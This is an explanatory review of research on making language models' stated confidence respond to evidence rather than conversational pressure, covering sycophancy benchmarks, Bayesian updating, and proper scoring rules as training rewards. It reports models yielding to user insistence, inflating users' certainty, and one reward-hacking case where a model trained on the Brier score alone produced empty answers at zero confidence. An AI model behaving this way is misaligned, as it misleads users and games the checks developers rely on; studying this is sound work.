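# Training AI models to state probabilities that respond to evidence and not to conversational pressure

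## What it means for a stated probability to respond only to evidence

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability for its answer if a user asks for one, and this probability is called its stated confidence. Statisticians and economists spent decades working out how to score probabilities from human forecasters and how to combine the reports of several people. Researchers now apply those methods to language models, but a model's stated confidence often changes when the user keeps talking.

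Suppose an importer asks a model whether a shipment needs a licence, and the model says it does, with 70% confidence. The importer replies, "Really? Are you sure?", and the model apologises and lowers the figure to 50%. Nothing in the importer's reply bears on customs law. Yet an importer who would have applied for the licence at 70% may now skip it, mistaking the model's reaction to their doubt for a second opinion. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that software can also use a model's confidence to route a hard query to a stronger model or to call in a human reviewer. A user who can talk the number up or down can influence those decisions too.

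*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured something close to the importer's case. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated confidence fell as the user kept sending messages, even when the user only asked for the answer again and accuracy stayed flat. The decline was mostly specific to that model. Answers can also change under pressure. On *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% at baseline but upheld correct work only 78.0% of the time when a student wrongly disputed it. By contrast, *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) found that the support Claude Fable 5 expressed for a claim in conversation barely changed with the user's attitude.

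A user's agreement can also push confidence too high. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) warns that affirming a user's misconception can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt". It reports that when people tried to discover a hidden rule, a GPT model with its default behaviour made them less likely to find it and inflated their confidence.

### How a language model comes to state a probability

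A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. During pre-training, they run vast amounts of text through the network and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. This yields a base model with broad knowledge.

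Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward answers that pass a check for correctness.

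A model generates a stated probability the same way it generates any other text. *ConfidenceBench* prompts the model to choose one of four options and give a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 is the right figure for a blind guess. If the model writes "70", it does so because those digits are likely to follow the preceding text. The procedure does not tie this number to the probabilities the network gave to the words of its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging as different signals, any of which can be accurate while another is not. Users rely on stated confidence and hedging rather than token probabilities.

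*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the stated number in three open models to an assessment that the model forms as it finishes its answer, stores, and reads out when asked for a number. In one experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the researchers copied the network's internal activity at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put it at the same place after a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Their other experiments supported the same explanation.

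In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs the stated number. Kumaran's experiment didn't include a user who objected to the answer, but if a stated number reflects readiness to stand by an answer, an objection could plausibly shift it without changing what the model knows about the question.

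Training on human preferences probably makes models both more overconfident at first and more likely to give way under pressure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* cites findings that this training pushes stated confidence towards certainty, and Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, note that people's ratings favour agreeable answers over accurate ones that challenge them. Researchers disagree about how much of the yielding comes from seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four frontier models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would read the answer also made little difference. They argue that the models give too much weight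 to assertions in their context, whoever makes them.

We can require a stated probability to respond only to evidence without taking a view on whether models have beliefs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments", and a user who acts on a probability needs it to respond only to evidence, whether or not it reflects a belief.

### Calibration

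The usual test of a stated probability is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so that about seventy of a hundred answers given at 70% are right. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, five of the fifteen models got a worse Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) than they would have by guessing at random among the four options and reporting 25% each time.

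*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration requirement to every turn of a conversation, given everything said so far. This is sensible, since a model that grows more confident as its answers get worse would fail it. But the requirement is weaker than it looks, as a worked example will show.

### Bayes' rule and a user who disagrees

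Bayes' rule fixes how far a probability should move when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

In the importer example, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that the shipment needs a licence, so the odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. This time the importer, who is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions of this kind, replies, "I don't think it does". The importer would say this 40% of the time if the shipment does need a licence and 60% of the time if it does not. The disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which lowers them to about 1.56 and the probability to 1.56/2.56, or about 0.61.

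Counting cases gives the same result. If a calibrated model gives 0.70 to each of 100 claims, 70 of them are true. The importer disputes 28 of the true claims and 18 of the 30 false ones, so 28 of the 46 disputed claims, or 61%, are true.

Disagreement from a user with reliability r multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/r. The table shows the warranted new probability for two starting probabilities.

| Reliability of the user who disagrees | Starting from 0.70 | Starting from 0.95 |
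|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A user who is right half the time provides no information, so the model's stated probability should not change when that user disagrees. It should drop below one half only when r, the rate at which the user is right, exceeds the starting probability. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) uses this threshold to define the correct response in its tests. The model should switch sides if and only if the reliability of the source contradicting it exceeds the model's initial confidence.

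Odds also reflect the distance between two probabilities better than percentages do, which is why Botas and colleagues measure it on a logarithmic scale of odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies the odds by only 1.2, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies them more than fivefold and needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

The calculation assumes that the importer's mistakes are independent of the model's, that the importer is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and that the importer would have spoken up either way. A real conversation can violate these assumptions, and repetition most clearly violates the first. If the importer insists three times and the model divides the odds by 1.5 each time, its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.41, and it now favors the other answer. Three people who were each right 60% of the time and judged independently would justify that drop, but one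 person saying the same thing three times justifies a drop only to 0.61.

The value of r is usually unknown too, but for a single disagreement the model can use the average of its possible values. If the importer is equally likely to be guessing, and so right 50% of the time, or to be right 70% of the time, the average is 60% and the answer is again 0.61.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to this calculation. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it that another model with a stated accuracy had picked the other option. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, its confidence in that answer moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. An overreaction of that size would lower the importer's 0.70 to about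 0.46. When the first answer was visible, Gemma tended to keep it, and its confidence rose even when the prompt offered no advice. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, so the results may not apply to stated probabilities.

### Resistance and responsiveness

The ratio in Bayes' rule also separates evidence from pressure. Evidence is anything in the conversation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Pressure is input that is meant to move the model but is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is one. Examples are bare insistence and a show of displeasure. Testimony, someone's assertion that a claim is true, is evidence in proportion to that person's reliability. Sycophancy is then moving further towards a user's view than the user's evidence warrants.

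The same words can be evidence in one case and pressure in another. *Resist and Update* (2026) bases its test on this, presenting the same disagreement sometimes as reliable testimony and sometimes as mere pressure or prestige, and treating a user who is right at random as "a strict null". Credentials are harder to classify, but a model that ignores them altogether loses information. Mohsin and colleagues count a user who explains how a drug moves through the body as supplying evidence, and one who writes "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as applying pressure. Botas and colleagues note that a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. The two positions are compatible if a claimed credential raises r only as far as the model has grounds to believe it and as far as it bears on the question.

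A model that responds only to evidence needs both resistance and responsiveness. Resistance is how well its answer or confidence stays the same under pressure, and responsiveness is how well it changes when real evidence arrives. Mohsin and colleagues define both formally. When the evidence is fixed, the model's distribution of responses should be the same with or without pressure. When the pressure is fixed, opposite bodies of evidence should produce different responses. This second condition requires only that the responses differ. When the response is a probability, we can also require it to change by the right amount.

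A model that never changes its probability has perfect resistance and no responsiveness, yet it can look well calibrated. In the hundred questions above, a model that stays at 0.70 whatever the importer replies is still right 70 times out of 100, so it passes a calibration check on both turns. The failure appears only when one splits the cases by whether the importer agreed. The model gives 0.70 to both groups, but 78% of the claims were true where the importer agreed (42 of 54) and 61% where the importer disagreed.

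Real models show the same trade-off between resisting pressure and responding to evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the conflicting answer came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, and that answer was correct on half of these questions. Training can directly weaken a model's response to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a case in which training Llama-3.1 only to withstand pressure reduced its ability to update on evidence more than it reduced its tendency to yield.

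Whether an update is warranted depends on the support available when the model makes it. Shapira and colleagues stress this because good evidence can favour the wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be right. If the shipment turns out to need a licence, the move from 0.70 to 0.61 was still correct. If it turns out not to need one, the model that dropped to 50% after "Are you sure?" moved toward the right answer by luck. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule to judge updates but don't assume that models compute it.

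An objection that offers no new evidence or argument can still lead to a justified change, because it may prompt the model to check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models have room to reason before replying, they correct their own errors after pushback more often than they abandon right answers. When a model finds an error this way, that error justifies the new probability. A fair test therefore compares the model's probability under pressure with a neutral reference, which is the probability the same model states without pressure, given the same question, evidence and room to reason.

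### Two bodies of theory

The first body of theory covers how to get an honest probability from a single reporter who may have reasons to distort it. If the outcome will eventually become known, one can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually hold. Economists call a scheme that makes honesty the best choice incentive compatible. If nobody will learn the outcome, one can look for a set of bets at the reporter's stated probabilities that loses money whatever happens, or score each report by how well it predicts another person's answer. Human forecasters respond to such schemes because they want the money or the reputation. A language model changes only if a developer trains it on the score, and only as far as training finds the behaviour that scores best.

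The second concerns combining many reports when someone may have manipulated a few of them. A plain average cancels errors that point in different directions, but one extreme report can shift it much further than it would shift a median. Prediction markets rely on traders who profit by correcting a manipulated price. For a language model, the reports might come from separate runs of the same question or from several models, with only one report coming from the conversation under pressure. Panels of people do well largely because their members know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share their training and many of their mistakes, and ten copies that read the same insistent message may all change their answers in response.

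## Measuring how far conversation moves a model's confidence

A user's disagreement can be evidence, so a drop in the model's confidence does not by itself show sycophancy. An experimenter has to work out how far the confidence should have moved and compare that with how far it did.

### The excess shift in log-odds

The comparison is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. Subtracting this warranted change from the observed change gives the excess shift:

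excess shift = (log-odds after − log-odds before) − ln(probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

In the importer example, the model starts at 0.70, which is 0.85 in log-odds. The importer, who is right 60% of the time, disagrees, which warrants a change of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If the model drops to 0.50, its log-odds fall by 0.85 to zero, so the excess shift is −0.44. If it stays at 0.70, the excess shift is +0.41, because it did not adjust for the importer's disagreement. If the importer had only asked "Are you sure?", no change would be warranted, and a drop to 0.50 would be an excess shift of −0.85.

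Kumaran and colleagues instead divided the observed change by the warranted change to get their figure of 2.58. A ratio is easy to read, but it is undefined when the warranted change is zero, which happens when the user applies pressure without giving new evidence.

Averaging the excess shift over many questions can hide errors in opposite directions. A model that overreacts by 0.44 on half the questions and ignores testimony worth 0.41 on the other half has an average close to zero, so experimenters also need to report the average size of the error, regardless of direction. A stated probability of 100% is another problem, because its log-odds are infinite. Experimenters have to cap it, and their choice of cap changes the measured shift. A fall from 100% to 90% counts as 2.4 with a cap of 99%, but 4.7 with a cap of 99.9%.

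A model may change its answer merely because someone asks again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, compared with 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Using a neutral reference as the "before" figure removes the effect of being asked again. If the model would have said 0.65 when asked again without any hint of doubt, the importer's disagreement moved it by only −0.62, and the excess shift is −0.21.

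Mentioning a rival answer can move a model's confidence more than disagreeing does. Tran separated the user's stance from the answer the user named, and for short factual questions the named answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest an explanation in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. A model that knows little about a subject may treat a claim's appearance in the prompt as a reason to believe it. They had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions separately, then added up its confidence in them, measured from token probabilities. The total was typically higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. A neutral reference for "I think it's Lisbon" should therefore mention Lisbon too, without endorsing it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks usually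 fix whether the user names an answer and never test how much that choice affects the result.

### Comparing the user's opinion with someone else's

In most conversations nobody knows how reliable the user is, so the warranted change is unknown. Atwell and colleagues get around this by comparing the user's opinion with the same opinion from another person. Their tasks have no certain answer: how a negotiation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Each prompt supplies some evidence and asks for the probability of an outcome, in one of three framings:

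1. The prompt contains no opinion.
2. A third party, identified only by a common first name, believes the outcome will occur.
3. The user believes it ("I believe…").

The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between framings. The change from the first framing to the second shows how much weight the model gives to anyone's opinion, and the change from the second to the third shows how much more it gives because the opinion is the user's. The models below answered directly with a percentage. The last two rows show Llama 3.2 1B after further training, described below. The two published changes do not always add up to the total.

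| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

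A shift of 0.15 would take a probability of 0.70 to 0.73, and a shift of 1.16 would take it to 0.88. All six original models shifted more when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third party's, but about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total shift appeared even with a third party's opinion. GPT-4o-mini is barely sycophantic if the third-party shift is the right response to an opinion. However, Shapira and colleagues found that models give too much weight to assertions from anyone, which suggests that the third-party shift can itself include an overreaction that this comparison would miss.

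The three framings are also separate prompts, so the model sees the opinion and the question together. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that experiments comparing several ways of measuring a model's view have not tested pressure on an answer the model had already given. The importer's objection comes after such an answer, and a model may respond to it differently than to an opinion included with the question.

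The normative measure shows whether the user's opinion pushes the model away from its own reasoning. The experimenters ask the model for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should state after the evidence. If they are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, the consistent answer is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. If the model says 0.75 without the user's opinion and 0.85 with it, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.18. If it says 0.55 and then 0.65, its error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02, but only because moving toward the user's opinion happened to offset its underreaction to the evidence.

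When a model had already gone too far and then moved further towards the user, its typical error (the root mean square) rose by between 0.03 and 0.21, depending on the model. When it had not gone far enough, the error fell by between 0.09 and 0.36. The error had to rise in the first case, because a number that is already too high gets less accurate as it rises, so only the size of that increase is informative.

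The normative measure has two limitations. It calculates the consistent answer without the user's opinion, so any weight a model gives to a knowledgeable user counts as an error. The models were also inconsistent before the user gave an opinion, with typical errors ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the opinion changed the overall error by less than 0.06 in every model, which is small by comparison.

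Atwell and colleagues then tried to correct the models with a calibration method. It adjusts the probability before the evidence to match known outcomes, then multiplies the odds after the evidence by the same factor as the odds before it. If calibration lowers the first probability from 0.70 to 0.60, its odds fall from 2.33 to 1.50, and a later probability of 0.85 becomes 0.78. This reduced the inconsistency, whereas adjusting only the first probability increased it. But the method did little about sycophancy, because multiplying the odds by the same factor in every framing does not remove the difference between framings. The total shift of Llama 3.2 3B fell only from 0.551 to 0.545.

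The experimenters also trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own most consistent answers, teaching it to give the same answer in all three framings. BayesDPO trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one closer to its own Bayesian result. Both made the model more consistent and cut its extra response to the user, from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. After BayesSFT, however, the response to a third party rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the deference had moved from the user to other people. When the experimenters sampled five answers per question instead of one, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34.

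### Varying evidence and pressure independently

Researchers can also write the evidence and the pressure themselves. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) does this in 36 scenarios, each with a claim such as "The patient should receive antibiotics". Each scenario has four versions, with relevant evidence only, pressure only, both or neither. The pressure comes from a manager, customer or other interested party who wants a particular conclusion but adds no relevant fact. *BeliefScope* averages the effect of pressure over the versions with and without evidence, and the effect of evidence over the versions with and without pressure, to get one number for each.

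Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning switched off, were asked for a probability from 0 to 100, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommended action. Evidence moved Qwen's stated probability 5.6 points in the right direction and pressure moved it 0.6 points, though the uncertainty ranges for both figures include zero. Pressure moved Llama's stated probability 8.6 points in the opposite direction to the one it demanded. Qwen's recommended actions followed pressure and showed no clear response to evidence, which a developer who checked only its probabilities would have missed.

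When Guo and Cui gave Llama the same prompts three times, its stated probabilities typically had a standard deviation of 11.6 points, which was larger than the effect of pressure. Qwen usually gave the same number each time. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore nearly useless for a model as variable as Llama, so the experimenter has to average over repeats and scenarios.

The choice of neutral reference message can reverse a result. Pressure moved Qwen's choices slightly towards the demanded conclusion when compared with a message in which the interested party took no side. It appeared to move them away from that conclusion when the reference message also encouraged attention to the evidence. This second message itself changed the model's behaviour, so using it as the reference distorted the estimate.

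Guo and Cui also told the models to disregard pressure. In Gemma 3 12B, which they added for a smaller test on 12 scenarios, the instruction lowered movement in the demanded direction by 9.0 points but raised total movement by 6.7 points, so part of the apparent resistance was movement in the opposite direction. A model that grows more confident because a user doubts it is still responding to pressure, but this change would count as an improvement on a test that measures only agreement with the user.

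### Persuasion over several turns

Users often argue over several messages. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six older models without a reasoning mode to accept a false answer, over as many as four rounds. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which used repetition, argument, and appeals to credibility and emotion. After each round, the researchers asked the yes-or-no question again, outside the conversation's history, and read the answer from the model's token probabilities. Their robustness score is the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

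GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.7% and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.5%. Larger models were not always more robust, since Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.3% and the 72B version scored 32.5%. These figures measure more than response to pressure, because some of the messages contained invented arguments and statistics, and a model that cannot check a statistic has some reason to take it seriously.

In a second experiment, the models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Among cases where a model eventually changed its answer, confidence started at 4.2 on average and declined in each round before the change. A test that records only answers would miss this decline. Asking for confidence also lowered robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Robustness fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, but rose for Llama 3.2 3B and on two of three datasets for Mistral 7B. Asking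 for the probability in a separate copy of the conversation would be safer, because the model would not carry the number into later turns.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 400 of the cases where models had given way. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6% on the test cases, but an instruction to maintain correct answers had already raised it to 95.0%. Llama 3.3 70B's robustness rose only from 13.1% to 13.7%. A model could score 100% either by recognising bad arguments or by ignoring all arguments.

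### When the model can check the claim

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied which circumstances make models give in to pressure. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 questions with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user pushed the same answer for three turns. The 13 pressure conditions were plain repetition, eight logical fallacies (such as a false appeal to authority) and four emotional framings. The researchers recorded whether the model had adopted the user's answer by the last turn, but did not ask it for probabilities.

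The type of question mattered far more than the tactic. A statistical model of the results had a McFadden's R², a measure of fit, of 0.523. Leaving out the type of question lowered this by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the language model's identity and 0.009 for the tactic. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than the fallacies or the emotional appeals.

Types of question differ both in how hard the user's claim is to check and in whether training discourages the model from agreeing with it, as with one side of a political dispute. To isolate the difficulty of checking, Yang and colleagues used logic puzzles, asking two questions about the same list of clues. A single clue refuted the wrong answer the user pushed on one question, while the other required the model to combine several clues. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when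 one clue was enough to refute it and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16. On plain factual questions, they did so in 1.3%.

Most of this yielding came from models that did not know the answer. Among the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not solve and 3.5% of conversations about those they usually solved. Some of the switches on unsolved puzzles may have been reasonable even though the user's answers were wrong, because a model that is only guessing can have good reason to trust a moderately reliable user.

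When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, adoption on the harder puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% and 12.5% respectively, and both models could now solve nearly all of those puzzles. Results from models with reasoning switched off can overstate how easily the same models yield to pressure in use, at least on questions they can work out.

### How much yielding comes from uncertainty

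Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured models' uncertainty before applying any pressure. They asked GPT-5.4 each multiple-choice question 50 times and six open models each question 100 times, then calculated the entropy of the answers. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same option and grows as its answers spread out. They then showed the model a new, wrong option and asked it to choose between that and its original answer. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded whether they switched answers rather than how their probabilities changed.

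Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, the average switching rate across the seven models was 10.1% when a model had always given the same answer and 37.6% when it had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. But models had always given the same answer to most questions, so uncertainty accounted for only a modest part of all switching. If each model had switched on every question at the rate it did when its answers never varied, the average on economics would have been 10.1% instead of 12.6%, a reduction of one-fifth, and the average on medical diagnosis would have been 29.0% instead of 31.3%. GPT-5.4's largest reduction was on business questions, from 20.4% to 13.9%, or about a third.

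This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that models mostly give way when they don't know the answer, but the two groups define knowing differently. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times has zero entropy, so Guo and colleagues count it as certain, while Yang and colleagues would count it as unable to solve the problem. A calibrated model could give the same answer to a hard diagnosis every time and still have good reason to reconsider, because consistency does not make an answer likely to be true. Guo and colleagues call all switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", which is probably an overstatement. How much of the switching is excessive depends on the model's accuracy on those questions as well as its consistency.

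The wording of the second message raises the same doubt. In their main experiment it was only "Consider this alternative option", which applies little pressure. Attributing the option to a senior economist or attending physician generally increased switching, as it should if the model believes the attribution. But the message didn't state how reliable the expert was, so we cannot say how large the increase should be.

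### Current frontier models

For the strongest current models, the closest measurements concern the support a model expresses in words and the numerical estimates it gives, rather than stated probabilities. Botas and colleagues had other language models read each prompt and response and judge what probability the writer seemed to assign to a claim. They then fitted a line for each claim:

log-odds of the response = a + b × log-odds of the user's attitude

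The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope b. The test excludes prompts that contain new evidence and uses questions on which a user is unlikely to know more than the model, so the warranted slope is close to zero. GLM-5.2 had the highest score among current flagship models, at 28. At that score, a user who goes from neutral to 90% sure moves the model's expressed support from 50% to about 65%.

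Claude Fable 5's score rose from about zero in conversation to 19 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as drafting a document based on it. The other flagships also scored higher on such tasks, with scores as high as 70. A conversational test alone would therefore understate how far these models go along with a user. Scores also depend on which model writes the prompts. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, but the ranking of models was much more stable.

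*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested newer models on professional judgment. Each model played an auditor estimating a reserve, such as the allowance for unpaid debts, for which the company had recorded less than the audit team expected. A challenger then called the estimate too high or too low without giving a reason. The baseline was a neutral request to confirm the estimate. The test covered twelve configurations of three GPT-6 models, three Claude 5.5 models and two open models, some with reasoning on and others with it off.

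The partner in charge of the audit moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings, and a peer and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates when the finance chief pushed for a lower reserve. The models yielded less when a promotion or a job was hinted at, and they often called the hint a threat to their independence. The hints also contained praise, however, which may explain part of the effect.

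Bayes' rule can justify some of this movement. A finance chief defending the company's figure would call the estimate too high whether or not it was, so the remark is almost no evidence about the right number. An outside reviewer has no such motive, so their disagreement could be informative. Auditing standards are stricter and call for a revision only when someone supplies new evidence or a reason. Neither Bayes' rule nor auditing standards explain why the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the higher, more cautious estimate, even when the same partner said the estimate was already too high.

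More reasoning did not make these models steadier. With reasoning off, the partner's challenge moved GPT-6 Sol's estimate by 5.6% of the gap between the company's figure and the team's, relative to the neutral request. At high effort, it moved the estimate by 10.1% of the gap. Gemma 4's estimate moved by 48% of the gap with reasoning off and 67% with it on. Reasoning had eliminated yielding on Yang and colleagues' puzzles, but a model can derive and check the answers to those. Wang's audit cases define no correct estimate that a model could use to check the partner's opinion, however long it reasons.

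## Using proper scoring rules as a training reward

The tests described so far compare a model's probability under pressure with its neutral reference. Resisting pressure only keeps the model at that reference, which helps the user little if the reference is wrong, and most models are overconfident even before anyone objects. Several research groups have tried to correct this overconfidence by using the scores that meteorologists and statisticians use to judge forecasters as a training reward.

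### Scores that make honesty the best report

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p and reports q. A scoring rule turns the report and the outcome into a number, here a loss, so lower is better. The rule is proper if the forecaster's expected loss is lowest when q equals p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

Some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration and so are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, so that a report of 0.70 is penalized by 0.30 if the event happens and 0.70 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 then expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.70, but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

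The Brier score squares the distance, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.70 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.70, 0.25 by reporting 0.50 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

The logarithmic score gives a loss of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is again lowest at q = p. The two scores differ most on extreme errors. Someone who reports certainty and is wrong receives a loss of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite loss under the logarithmic score.

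Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the squared score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described the general form of such scores, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended the theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and stated probability q, any non-negative weight w(q) gives a proper score if the slope of the expected loss equals w(q) × (q − p). The Brier score uses a constant weight of 2. The logarithmic score uses 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is near 0 or 1.

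### Why a reward for correct answers encourages overconfidence

Developers often train a model to reason by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states, so training never penalises a false claim of certainty. "I don't know" also gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

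Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly but almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its Brier score was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty on every question.

The same researchers also measured expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On six question sets outside the training data, the error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after, although accuracy barely changed.

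### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A weather forecaster doesn't control the weather, but a model that rates its own answer also chooses that answer. It can therefore improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict, most easily by writing something certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model they had trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

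Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the reward for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

For each training question, the model writes 32 responses. Each contains reasoning, an answer, a passage on what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the responses that scored above the average for that question. When q is 0.70, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.91 and a wrong answer gets −0.49.

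An answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

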